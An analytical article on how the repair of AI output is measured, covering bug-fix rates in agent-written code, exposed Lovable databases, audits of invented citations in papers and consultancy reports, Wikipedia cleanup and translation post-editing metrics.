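Unlike a warning, which predicts that something may go wrong, a bug fix means that somebody thought something had. In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) followed every line added to 182 projects between May 2025 and May 2026 and identified the later commit, if any, that changed or removed it. They compared AI and human lines within the same project using a hazard ratio, the rate at which AI lines get changed divided by the rate for human lines.

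For changes of all kinds, the ratio was 1.11 (confidence interval 0.85 to 1.45), so there was no clear difference between AI and human lines. For bug fixes, it was 1.49 (1.05 to 2.12). Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0 percent of AI lines and 2.7 percent of human lines. The ratio for all changes was higher in projects that merged more pull requests without review, by about 6 percent for each additional 10 percentage points of unreviewed merges.

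Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, counted pull requests instead of lines. They looked for bug fixes to the same files within 30 days of each pull request's merge, then had people and an AI model judge whether each fix repaired a bug the pull request had introduced. Of the pull requests by AI agents, 22.9 percent had a candidate fix, but only 4.5 percent had a verified one. Counting every candidate fix would have overstated the rate about fivefold.

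The comparison with people covers merges from the first half of 2025. Of 2,012 agent merges, 3.68 percent needed a verified fix, compared with 2.34 percent of 4,063 human merges. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent merges, with an interval from 1.10 to 2.39.

These two results agree, but Rahman and colleagues show how easily such results can change with the method of analysis. They analysed the survival of 854,139 lines from 2,802 pull requests in 88 ways, varying choices such as how to track a line and whether to count each line or each pull request once. In almost every analysis, lines from agents that a developer supervises, mostly Copilot, appeared to last longer than human ones, though many of the differences were too small to be clear. For Devin, which works more independently, the result depended on the statistical method. When every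 line counted as independent evidence, Devin's code was changed sooner than human code in 15 of 22 analyses that compared code across projects. But a single commit can alter a thousand lines at once, and only 3 of the 22 gave that result after allowing for the way lines in the same project change together.

Sorting changes by purpose is just as fragile. *Will It Survive?* (2026), the earlier study that Rahman and colleagues re-examined, at first treated "auth" as a sign of preventive work. This rule matched "Co-authored-by", which agents add to their commits, so AI code appeared to get far more preventive maintenance than it did. In Rahman and colleagues' study, keyword rules agreed poorly with human judges, whereas language models agreed with the judges about as well as two people agree with each other. After correction for the models' errors, about a quarter of the commits that changed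 AI code fixed faults, about the same share as for human code.

When Rahman and colleagues imitated Xia and Miller's design on their own data, the corrective ratio was 0.68 with labels based mainly on keywords and 1.37 with labels from language models. Neither was clearly different from 1, so one study's figure for corrective work shouldn't carry much weight alone. These results don't refute the 1.49 that Xia and Miller found, because their data was more recent and their labels matched a human judge's very closely in a sample of 100.

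Agent code from this period probably needed more fixes than human code in the same projects, but only a little over one more per hundred merges. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days and found that programmers reverted Codex's work about half as often as human work, and Devin's about 1.3 times as often. Much of this evidence concerns agents from early and mid-2025, and the models behind them have improved greatly since.

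Earlier industry reports were more pessimistic. GitClear, which sells software for analysing code, measured churn over millions of changed lines and reported that it was rising as AI assistance spread. But a rise in overall churn doesn't show whether the rewritten lines came from AI or from people. *Will It Survive?* compared the two over the first 14 days after a merge. In that time, people or agents changed 8.3 percent of lines from supervised agents, 12.0 percent of Devin's and 9.6 percent of human lines. Fast churn was therefore not a general feature of AI code in those projects.

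### Faults that tests and reviewers miss

Some faults lead to a bug fix only long after the code is accepted. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) describes agents that write a new function when the project already has one for the same job. Both functions work, so tests pass, and reviewers' comments on such pull requests are neutral or even positive. Problems arise when a programmer finds an error in one copy and doesn't know about the other. He et al. found no clear rise in duplication after projects adopted Cursor, but they measured it with SonarQube, which looks for repeated passages of code and would miss a function that does the same job with different code.

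Other code works but is hard to build on. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) tested this with pairs of consecutive changes. The first change was made by either an agent or a person, and an AI then made the second. Across four benchmarks and four models, the AI more often did worse when building on the agent's version. A benchmark that grades only the first change would miss this problem, which makes it a good example of an escaped failure. The experiment didn't test people making the second change, so human programmers may find agent code easier or harder to extend than the AI did.

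Code histories are a poor source of evidence on failures under load, such as when a program that works for ten users crashes with ten thousand. The crash is recorded in server logs, which companies rarely publish, and the commit that later fixes it may be described only as "improve performance".

Security faults are better documented, especially in vibe-coded applications. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) catalogues 1,186 vulnerabilities. The largest group, at 29 percent, is broken access control, where the program fails to check whether a user is allowed to see or change something, and it affected 64 percent of the applications. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025) scanned seven early prototypes and found missing login checks, and passwords and access keys written directly into the code, where anyone who obtains the code can read them. Seven prototypes are too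 few to estimate how common these faults are, but they are similar to those in the 2026 paper.

### The open databases of Lovable apps

Lovable builds web applications from a written description. Suppose a private tutor uses it to make a booking site that stores names, phone numbers and lesson times in Supabase, an online database service that Lovable apps commonly use.

On a conventional website, the visitor's browser contacts a server, which checks who the visitor is and sends only the data that person may see. Semafor's *The hottest new vibe coding startup Lovable is a sitting duck* compares this to delivering people's mail instead of letting them wander round the post office. In many Lovable apps, the browser contacts the database directly, using a key that anyone can find in the page's code. The data therefore has to be protected by row-level security, a set of database rules that determine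 which rows each user may read or change. If those rules are missing or too loose, anyone can get data from the database.

The tutor tests the site by signing in as a pupil, Ana, and opening "My lessons". The page fetches Ana's rows from the database and displays them correctly, but a stranger can use the page's database key to fetch everyone's rows.

| What the tester does | Correct result | Result without row rules |
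|---|---|---|
| Signs in as Ana and opens "My lessons" | Ana's lessons | Ana's lessons |
| Signs in as Ana and books a lesson | The site saves the booking | The site saves the booking |
| Asks the database for all lessons without signing in | Refusal | Every pupil's details |
| Changes a booking without signing in | Refusal | The database accepts the change |

A functional test covers the first two rows, which are what the tutor asked for, so the faulty site passes. The fault shows up only if somebody tries to do something the site should not allow. A benchmark that runs an app and checks its features would miss the same kind of fault, however many features it checked.

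Palmer's *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (2025) dates the discovery of this flaw to 20 March 2025 and says that Lovable's applications often lacked secure rules. According to the technical record, *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), attackers could write to some of the databases as well as read them. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-23236* reports more than 170 exposed applications. Social media posts collected in Intruder's *CVE-2025-48757* say that somebody had scanned 1,645 applications, which would mean about 10 percent were exposed, but the posts are weak evidence for the number scanned.

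Lovable disputes that the flaw is its own, arguing that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting the application's data, according to *CVE-2025-48757 Detail*, the entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Semafor reports that in April 2025 Lovable told users that sites built with it were "pretty much guaranteed to be secure", but acknowledged that a badly configured Supabase database could expose data. The company therefore knew about the general risk, but a tutor who had read that promise had little reason to look for it.

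Positive Technologies also mentions a leak of 18,697 student records caused by an inverted login check. If the check was fully inverted, it would have locked out signed-in users, and a basic test would have revealed the problem. The leak would then be stronger evidence of a lack of testing than of the limits of functional tests.

The problem continued after it was publicized. KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026) reports an audit by Crissy Field, a German security firm, of Lovable projects captured by a web archive between December 2025 and September 2026. Of the 34,545 that used Supabase, 24,664 (71 percent) sent database records to visitors who had not logged in. Much of that may be harmless, since some records, such as a shop's product list, are meant to be public. The 7,403 projects (21 percent) whose records included email addresses are more worrying, although some of those addresses will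 be contacts the owner meant to publish. Unlike a count of repair jobs, the audit shows what share of projects exposed records, but it covers only sites the archive had found.

Security firms gain customers from findings like these, so it matters whether outsiders can check them. Two accounts of research by another firm, Red Access, don't match. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that the firm found 380,000 publicly accessible items made with four tools, including about 5,000 with sensitive corporate data. PPC Land's *Vibe coded apps are exposing corporate and personal data*, which follows a report in WIRED, describes 5,000 apps with essentially no security, close to 2,000 of which appeared to expose private data. Axios also reports that some of the tools made apps public unless the user changed a setting. In those cases, the AI may have written sound code that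 the platform published too widely.

### Repairing or rebuilding

The missing rule can be easy to add, but the rest of the repair depends on what has already leaked. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents whose founder said that AI had written all the code, had a Supabase database that anyone could read and change. *AI批量造App，也在批量埋雷* (wiwi, 2026) reports that the security firm Wiz found 1.5 million access tokens, 35,000 email addresses and private messages in it. Closing the database does not make a copied token safe, so each one needs replacing, even if the site is rebuilt from scratch. Neither repair can make the leaked messages private again.

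Rebuilding is a more serious option when the code is tangled, but code histories don't show when it is cheaper than repair. They record what changed and when, not how many hours the work took. They can also make the worst cases look good. If a team abandons an AI-written program and starts again in a new project, the old lines stop changing, so a survival study would count them as lasting. Xia and Miller reduced this risk by including only projects with regular recent activity.

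The cost also depends on who does the work. According to a summary by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025) found that AI-assisted code needed more rework to meet projects' standards, and that this work fell disproportionately on experienced core developers. An hour of their time costs more than an hour of a beginner's time, so a project could save hours overall and still lose money.

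### Human code needs repair too

People also write faulty code, so the studies above include comparison groups. Agent merges had a 3.68 percent rate of verified fixes, but human merges needed fixes at nearly two-thirds of that rate, so the use of agents doesn't account for all of it. The Lovable and Red Access figures on open databases include no such comparison. Human developers also misconfigure Supabase, and neither set of figures shows how often.

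Some evidence suggests that AI code causes fewer bugs. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million code repositories, examined who had made the previous change to the same file in more than 60 million bug-fix commits by people. Each of the three agents studied had made that change less often than its share of the project's commits would predict. However, the previous change did not necessarily cause the bug. More importantly, the measure includes only fixes by people, so it misses any mistakes that agents repair themselves and could make AI code look less buggy than it is.

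Agents make many of the fixes to AI-written code. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the agent that wrote the merged code also opened 69.6 percent of the verified fixes to it, and people opened 27.4 percent. Xia and Miller found that agents made close to half of the bug-fix changes to AI lines. Rahman and colleagues found that people made 87.7 percent of the commits that changed agent code, but that figure is compatible with the others because it includes changes made for any reason, such as adding features. Some apparent repairs may also be agents finishing their original work. Rahman and colleagues examined 20 cases in which Devin had changed its own code, and 14 of them continued the original task or a series of similar ones.

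Self-repair can badly distort a count of human repairs. Applying Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' shares to their fix rates gives a rough idea of how much:

| Per 1,000 merges | Verified fixes | Fixes that people opened |
|---|---|---|
| Agent pull requests | 37 | 10 |
| Human pull requests | 23 | 21 |

The numbers in the last column are approximate because the shares come from a somewhat larger set of merges than the rates. But anyone who counted only human fixes would conclude that agent code needed half as much repair as human code, when it needed about 1.6 times as much. A company that paid freelancers for those fixes would pay less as it moved to agents, even as the number of faults rose.

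Its own programmers might not notice much relief. In Xia and Miller's projects, each 10-percentage-point rise in the share of agent-written code was associated with about 9 percent higher odds that a human commit in the following month was corrective. People may also do part of the work on a fix that an agent opens. For example, someone may have to notice that a checkout total is wrong and tell the agent, but the history may show only the agent's account.

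## Audits of published documents and the cleanup of content

Court lists and repair listings include only faults that somebody noticed. Auditors check a whole body of documents, including the parts nobody has complained about, so they can report how often faults occur. Scientific references suit this method because a cited paper either exists or doesn't, and public databases list most real papers.

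### Counting references to papers that do not exist

For *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. They drew on three archives of preprints, which are papers posted before peer review: arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science and law). They also took a 10 percent random sample from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

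A program read the title in each reference, searched for it in an index built from two scholarly databases, and found 95.1 percent of the references. Many of the rest were not academic works or had titles that the program had misread. A language model removed the non-academic items, which reduced the unmatched share to 2.33 percent, and rereading the titles reduced it to 1.54 percent. The researchers then searched Google Scholar for the remaining references.

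Some references that fail all these steps are still real, such as an article in an obscure journal. To allow for them, Zhao and colleagues used the years before ChatGPT as a baseline. The unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022 and then rose, and they count only the excess as hallucination. In simplified form, with *u* as the unmatched share,

$$\text{hallucination rate}_t = u_t - u_{\text{before ChatGPT}}$$

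If 0.5 percent of references had no match in 2021 and 0.9 percent had none in 2025, the estimated rate of invented references in 2025 would be 0.4 percent. The method estimates the rate for the whole collection but does not identify which references are invented.

| Archive | Papers audited | Rate, August 2025 | Estimated invented references that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 1,465,145 | 0.39% | 3,353 |
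| bioRxiv | 261,928 | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 421,698 | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 374,807 | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The last figure appears to cover all of PubMed Central, not just the sample. SSRN has by far the highest rate, but PubMed Central accounts for nearly two-thirds of the monthly total because it contains so many more references. Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 invented references across the four archives in 2025. Their data end in August, so the estimate includes a projection for the last four months of the year.

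They also conclude that the errors are spread thinly over many papers. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by only 0.1 points. A journal therefore can't solve the problem by screening out a few terrible manuscripts.

SSRN may be an exception. The share of papers there with at least half their references unmatched rose by 2.0 points. If those papers have reference lists of ordinary length, they alone add at least 1.0 point to the site's rate, about half of its 1.91 percent. Most affected papers on SSRN could therefore contain only a few invented references, while a small group contains about half of the total.

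### What moderators and journals let through

arXiv's moderators reject some submissions before they appear. Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 rejected manuscripts and found that invented references made up 2.2 percent of the references in them by August 2025, several times the rate in accepted papers. Even so, they estimate that 78.8 percent of non-existent citations passed moderation. This doesn't mean that moderators looked at those citations and missed the fault. arXiv doesn't design its moderation to check reference lists, and the other 21.2 percent probably went out with manuscripts that had other problems.

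Journals have more opportunity to catch such errors, since editors and reviewers read the paper and authors revise it. The researchers traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions and found that 85.3 percent of the hallucinated references were still there. If some of these were real works missing from the databases, editors were right to keep them, and the figure for invented ones would be lower. The sample also includes only preprints that were eventually published, so it leaves out any that a journal rejected because of their references. The most influential tenth of biomedical journals had markedly lower rates than the rest, but across the broad middle range a journal's standing made little difference.

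### Why the true number could be higher or lower

The audit counts only invented titles. It misses references that pair a real title with the wrong authors, and real papers cited for claims they do not contain. Zhao and colleagues consider miscited papers more common than invented titles and much harder to detect.

The Google Scholar step will also miss more invented references over time. It accepts a reference if several papers have cited a work with the same title, even when Google Scholar has no record of the work itself. An invented reference can therefore pass once several papers have copied it. The researchers found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that exist only as citations in other papers.

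A change in what authors cite could instead inflate the estimate. The baseline removes ordinary errors only if they stay as common as they were before ChatGPT. But computing researchers now cite many blog posts and descriptions of AI models, which scholarly databases often lack. If the cleaning step misses more of these each year, the count of apparent hallucinations will rise. Zhao and colleagues find higher rates in fields and papers whose wording suggests more AI use, which supports their explanation, but those fields may also cite the most blog posts.

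Even a perfect count of hallucinated references would not give the failure rate of AI, because the denominator is all references, and people presumably found most of them without AI. In experiments that Zhao and colleagues cite, 19.9 to 91.4 percent of the references that language models generated were hallucinated. The rate in published documents is far lower because it also covers references that people found and excludes hallucinated ones that authors removed before posting.

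### How much audits disagree

Maxim Topaz, who develops AI for healthcare at Columbia University, knew about hallucinations, but an AI tool he used to polish a paper still inserted an invented source. The journal questioned the citation before publication. *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work* (Bove, 2026) reports that this led Topaz to audit other people's papers.

His team's letter in *The Lancet* covers nearly 2.5 million articles from January 2023 to mid-February 2026. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* reports a total of 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one invented reference. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

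The *Lancet* audit found far fewer invented references than Zhao and colleagues did, although both teams used PubMed Central. The papers in Zhao and colleagues' sample have about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27 percent implies roughly 1,400 invented references per 10,000 papers. The *Lancet* audit found about 57 per 10,000 papers in early 2026, when the problem should have been worse.

Much of the gap probably comes from the rules for counting. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) reports that Topaz's team could check only references with an identifier, such as a DOI, the permanent code that publishers give an article, so the audit excluded invented references without one. The team counted a reference if the identifier's record did not match it and no major database contained the title. Practical Neurology adds that the team estimated how many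 of the references it counted were truly fabricated, but not how many fabricated ones it had missed. The true number is probably somewhere in the wide range between the two estimates. Both teams found that the sharpest rise began in mid-2024.

An audit's errors can far outnumber the fabrications it is meant to find. In January 2026 an audit of 50 survey papers about language models concluded that 17 percent of their citations led nowhere. Its author withdrew the figure in November. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) reports a recheck of the papers from their original source files, which found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14 percent. The first program had extracted references from PDFs, where spaces often disappear, so it read a valid DOI and the web address after it as one long code that led nowhere. None of the 939 citations it flagged was a fabrication.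 It also extracted nothing from 16 papers, including three that contained nine of the 13 fabrications.

Nine of the 13 were what İlter calls chimeras, which combine parts of real publications into one that doesn't exist. Two of these had the correct identifier for the paper they distorted, so a reader who clicked the link would have found a real paper on the right subject. The confidence interval for İlter's rate is 0.08 to 0.25 percent, but it was calculated as if each reference were independent. Eleven of the 13 were in just two papers, so another 50 papers could easily give a very different result.

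Audits of a single field can check every suspicious reference by hand. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) began with 464 suspicious references and confirmed only 30, in 14 papers. At the largest venue in the study, the number confirmed rose from 3 in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three language-technology conferences over 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference.

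### A fault that tests had already revealed

Invented references are poor evidence of an escaped failure, because researchers had been measuring them since 2023. Newer models with web search still make errors in references. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave three such models the title and first author of 931 papers and asked for a full reference to each. The models got 83.6 percent of fields, such as the year or the journal, right, but only 50.9 percent of references were right in every field.

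If errors in the nine fields were independent, about 20 percent of references would have been fully correct (0.836⁹). The actual share was higher because errors cluster, for instance when a model describes a different paper altogether. Letting the models revise their answers against publishers' records raised the share to 78.3 percent, so developers can prevent many of these errors without a better model.

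Checking references after the fact is difficult. Badalova and Mayr tried five free checking tools on 104 references, of which 33 were faulty. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33, but it also flagged 36 of the 71 good ones. If a journal used it on 1,000 references, three of them invented, and the error rates were the same, it would probably catch all three. It would also flag about 500 real references that somebody would then have to look up. The least strict of the five tools, HalluCiteChecker, flagged 20 of the good references and missed 15 of the faulty ones.

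Conference organisers can catch many errors if they are willing to check for them. Badalova and Mayr report that the ACL 2026 conference checked final versions before publication and found citations to non-existent literature in more than 100 accepted papers.

### Correcting or retracting a paper

Published papers rarely get repaired. When Topaz's team did its audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4 percent of the affected papers. Some of those papers had been out for only weeks, and the publishers may not have known about the fault. Meanwhile, readers may spend an hour looking for a study that nobody conducted, or trust a conclusion that relies on it.

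Editors disagree about how to handle papers with fabricated references. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former editors of medical journals, want to retract any paper with a hallucinated reference. They argue that authors are responsible for the whole paper, and that retractions would make others more careful. Topaz would retract only when the invented sources are central to the conclusions, as they may be in one paper where 18 of 30 references appear to be fake. In his data, 91 percent of affected papers had one or two fabricated references, and he thinks many of these are honest mistakes that a correction could fix.

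Topaz's rule seems fairer to authors whose results don't depend on the invented source. But an editor must work out what each reference was supporting, and deleting the reference may leave a claim without evidence. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, criticised the audit for not separating essential references from incidental ones. He considers inaccurate or biased citations of real papers a bigger problem.

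### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. Deloitte's final report, dated 4 July 2025, cited some sources that did not exist. Christopher Rudge, who researches welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed this and alerted journalists.

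Letters released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations show that a journalist sent it a list of faults in the report on 22 August. On six pages, the report cited two works by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed. It also cited a real article by Terry Carney under a false title and used it to justify a technical design principle, but according to the journalist's message, the article argued against excessive conditions on welfare.

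The department had agreed that Deloitte could use AI to analyse computer code. Deloitte told another ministry that it had also used AI to complete and format citations and to summarise a court case, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. The employment department complained that Deloitte had apologised for badly transcribed references without mentioning AI as the cause.

Deloitte sent a corrected version on 26 September, and the department published it a week later, about three months after the date on the original. Deloitte said its findings and recommendations were unaffected. Its list of changes includes a new disclosure of AI use, which covers only the technical work that the department had approved.

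Rudge had doubts about the corrections too. NDTV quotes him as saying that Deloitte had replaced each fake reference with five or more new ones, rather than with a single real one. If a consultant had based a claim on a particular study, restoring that study would have been enough. A set of new references suggests that somebody looked for support after the claim was in the report. The new sources may still support it, but a reader can't assume that the original analysis relied on them.

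Deloitte refunded the department the final instalment of A$97,587.11, roughly 22 percent of a contract that CFO Dive puts at about A$440,000. Rudge, who was neither the client nor the supplier, repaired part of a commercial product. The department's staff also spent weeks on the letters and meetings.

### KPMG's report on AI agents

KPMG published *Total Experience*, a report on how companies use AI agents to serve customers, in October 2025. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI text and false citations, found inaccuracies in the report that it attributed to AI. According to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*, UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Transport for London and the Swiss railways told the Financial Times that KPMG had misdescribed how they use AI. KPMG withdrew the report after about eight months online and began an investigation.

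GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* assessed whether each of the 45 citations accurately identified a real source, and then whether that source supported the claim. The investigators could not identify a source for 12. The table compares the two judgements for the other 33.

| How well the citation identifies its source | Supports the claim | Partly supports it | Does not support it |
|---|---|---|---|
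| Accurate (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Doubtful (12) | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Hallucinated, by GPTZero's definition (16) | 6 | 4 | 6 |

Only one of the five accurate citations fully supported its claim. Six of the 16 that GPTZero calls hallucinated also did, because they referred to a relevant web page and only garbled its title. The numbers are small, GPTZero had to guess which page some citations referred to, and it gains customers from findings like these, but anyone can check its examples. The report cited a 2019 press release from a Japanese railway company as evidence of AI agents, although the release never mentions AI. In another cited source, about a Dutch telecoms company, the "agents" are human employees.

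A tool that looks up references would therefore have been of limited help to KPMG, as it is with misrepresented cases in legal briefs.

KPMG published the report to promote itself, so it had no client to refund. Journalists and GPTZero checked the report, and the organisations it misdescribed had to deny its claims. KPMG withdrew the report, but trade publications and a Czech newspaper had already covered it, and GPTZero found AI chatbots citing it.

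Other institutions have had to withdraw whole documents. The Next Web also reports that South Africa withdrew its national AI policy after at least six of its 67 academic citations turned out to be invented. AB, an accountancy body's magazine, reports that EY Canada recalled a study of loyalty schemes in May 2026 after one investigation found hallucinations in up to 60 percent of its references. These cases all became public because somebody checked the citations, so they don't show how often consultants' reports contain errors that are harder to find.

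### Wikipedia's volunteers

Unpaid editors do this repair on Wikipedia. Some of them formed WikiProject AI Cleanup in 2023 to find and fix poor AI-generated text, and they maintain a public guide to the signs of AI writing. Editors normally discuss a doubtful article for about a week before an administrator deletes it, even though someone can generate such an article in a minute.

In August 2025 the English-language Wikipedia adopted criterion G15, which lets an administrator delete a page without discussion if it is clearly AI-generated and nobody reviewed it. The evidence can be leftover chatbot text addressed to the user, references that cannot exist, or nonsensical citations. An AI-written article with real sources and no such traces can be deleted only through the ordinary process.

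Patrollers of new pages find some of these articles within minutes, while others may stay up until a knowledgeable reader finds them. Wikipedia records when each page appeared and when and why an administrator deleted it, so a researcher with access to those records could calculate how long the faulty pages lasted and what share of new pages they made up. These figures would mostly measure obvious carelessness. If people learned to delete the chatbot's greeting before posting, G15 deletions would fall even if the articles were no more accurate.

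### What rewriting AI text to sound human repairs

Some clients hire freelancers to "humanise" AI text, and software is now marketed for the same purpose. Whether this repairs anything important depends on what the rewriter changes. For example, KPMG claimed that a Japanese railway used AI agents to predict disruptions, but its source did not support the claim. A rewriter could remove the stock phrases, vary the sentences and make the passage pleasant to read without correcting that error. Correcting it requires fact-checking, which is slower and may not be included when a client asks for a human tone.

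Rewriting can make text more useful. If a bakery's website says its loaves are "crafted with passion", an editor might ask the owner for details customers want, such as what is in the loaves and when they come out of the oven, and publish those instead. But most of the improvement comes from the owner's answers, so a freelancer who receives only the AI text has little to add.

The least useful kind of humanising only changes wording to get past an AI detector. Badalova and Mayr point out that such detectors don't check whether references exist, so a good score is not evidence that they do. Zhao and colleagues found more invented references in manuscripts with stronger signs of AI writing, which gives an editor some reason to look more closely when those signs are present. Removing the signs without checking the references may therefore do harm, because an editor loses that reason to look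 while any invented references remain.

A buyer could find out what a humanising service repairs by comparing texts before and after the service edits them. A fact-checker would count the false statements in both versions, and a few readers would try to answer practical questions from each. If only the AI detector score improves, the service has repaired only the text's appearance.

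## Machine translation, where repair effort is already a metric

Translation agencies have compared texts before and after repair for decades. They were paying people to correct machine translations long before chatbots existed. By 2020 this work, called post-editing, had become the dominant method of translation, according to industry data that Terribile (2023) cites in *Is post-editing really faster than human translation?*

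In light post-editing, the translator fixes whatever would mislead a reader and leaves clumsy phrasing alone. Full post-editing aims for a text as good as a human translation. Light post-editing may be enough for an engineer who wants the gist of a Japanese bug report, but a company will want full post-editing for its website.

Hans Krings's 2001 book *Repairing Texts*, which researchers still build on, divides repair effort into three kinds. Temporal effort is the time the work takes. Technical effort is the deleting, inserting and reordering. Cognitive effort is the thinking, which researchers can measure only indirectly, for example from pauses between keystrokes. A translator may spend ten minutes finding out what an abbreviation stands for and then change two letters or none.

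### Counting the edits

A common measure of technical effort is the human-targeted translation edit rate (HTER), which Snover, Dorr and colleagues introduced in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation* (2006). Someone corrects a machine translation until it is fluent and has the right meaning, changing as little as possible. A program then looks for the fewest edits that turn the machine's version into the corrected one. An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one word, or moves a run of words, and each edit counts as one however far the words move.

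$$\text{HTER} = \frac{\text{insertions} + \text{deletions} + \text{substitutions} + \text{shifts}}{\text{words in the corrected text}}$$

Snover and colleagues originally divided the number of edits by the average length of existing reference translations, because "crafty annotators" could otherwise lower the score by writing long corrections. They also counted punctuation marks as words. The word counts in the examples below exclude punctuation, and both corrected sentences have 20 words.

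| Machine translation | Correction | Edits | HTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who take this medicine should drink a big glass of water with each meal and rest during one hour. | "big" becomes "large", "each" becomes "every", "during" becomes "for" | 3 | 0.15 |
| Patients who take this medicine should drive a car or use heavy machines until the day after their treatment. | "not" goes in after "should" | 1 | 0.05 |

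The advice about drinking is slightly awkward but harmless, and "big" and "each" weren't wrong. The advice about driving is dangerous. HTER is three times as high for the drinking advice because it measures how much somebody changed, regardless of how much the change mattered. A light post-editor would leave the synonyms alone, so the edit counts should reflect severity somewhat better. If the post-editor overlooks the missing "not", HTER is 0, the same as for a perfect translation.

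Carol Bereuter, a medical translator, has seen a real error of this kind, in which an AI translation rendered the Greek letter μ, which stands for micro, as milli. *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden* (Colliander, 2026) reports the case, drawing on BBC interviews. The error makes a dose a thousand times too high, but correcting it takes a single edit.

Serious errors are also a small share of the total. The Open Knowledge Association, a Swiss non-profit that translates Wikipedia articles with AI, studied 119 articles in ten language pairs. Its translators changed 27 percent of the AI's text before publication. Three in four corrections fixed errors the AI had introduced, and 5 to 6 percent of those errors changed the meaning. So only about 4 in 100 corrections repaired a change of meaning by the AI, and an edit count mostly measures other kinds of correction.

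HTER still tracks quality fairly well as a rough average. Snover and colleagues tested it on 100 Arabic sentences that two systems had translated into English. Its correlation with the average rating of two human judges was 0.63, while the judges' correlation with each other was only 0.48.

### Translated's "time to edit"

Translated, an Italian translation company, measures time instead. Its "time to edit" is how long a professional spends checking and correcting a machine translation, divided by the number of words in the source text. Translated's *This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI* presents the metric as a gauge of progress towards human-level translation. The company first showed the data at a conference in 2022.

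The records covered over 2 billion edits by 136,000 freelancers. The average editing time fell from about 3.5 seconds per word in 2015 to about 2 seconds, according to TNW's *AI translation firm unveils ‘world-first’ timeline to singularity* (2023). Translated fitted a straight line to the data and expected the average to reach 1 second per word in around five years, which is roughly how long a top professional takes to check a colleague's translation that needs no changes.

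The straight line can't continue indefinitely, since it would reach zero in the early 2030s. *The path to signularity is not linear*, from Logrus Global, another language company, argues that the curve will flatten because each halving of an AI system's error rate takes far more resources than the last. If the time kept falling by the same percentage each year as it did from 2015 to 2022, it would reach 1 second around 2031 instead of 2028. Both curves fit the start and end points, so the date depends heavily on which one the forecaster chooses.

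The average also depends on which sentences Translated counted. It left out sentences that translators hadn't edited, which include the machine's clearest successes, and those that took more than 10 seconds per word, which probably include some of its worst failures. It also kept only six major languages. If a better system produced twice as many flawless sentences, the average could stay the same or even rise, because those sentences wouldn't be counted. Translated also had an interest in the trend, since most of its translators had moved from Google's engines to its own product, ModernMT.

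Translated has since promoted other measures. In Translated's *A Comprehensive Assessment of Lara's Translation Capabilities*, reviewers marked errors in translations by its newer system, Lara, and by professional translators, without knowing who or what had produced them. Translated's *The Power of Languages* reports 2.4 errors per thousand words for Lara. The Lara assessment also scored translation systems by the share of sentences that at least two of three professionals approved, a kind of score the company still used in 2026. Translated's *The world's most reliable AI translator* reports 82 percent for Lara 3, 80 percent for both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 73 percent for DeepL and 66 percent for Google Translate.

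None of these figures extends the original series. *This singularity could arrive in just four years*, published by the news site OKDIARIO in March 2026, still put the current time to edit at about 2 seconds, although the linear trend would have put it near 1.3 by then. The article probably repeats the old number, so it doesn't show that progress stopped. Machine translation has clearly improved, but the forecast of 1 second remains untested.

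### How well edits predict time and quality

An agency could count edits instead of timing the work if edits predicted time well. Terribile checked this in the records of TranslateMedia, an agency whose 879 linguists translated or post-edited 90 million words between 2019 and mid-2021. The correlation between editing speed and the share of the machine's text that linguists changed was −0.37 (Kendall's tau). This means that in roughly 68 percent of pairs of jobs, the one with more editing was slower, compared with 50 percent if editing and speed were unrelated. When the count also included edits to passages reused from earlier translations, the correlation weakened to −0.19, or about 60 percent of pairs.

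TranslateMedia's software deletes any pause longer than two minutes. This removes coffee breaks, but also the time a translator spends looking up a drug name or reading the client's instructions, so the recorded time leaves out some of the hardest thinking.

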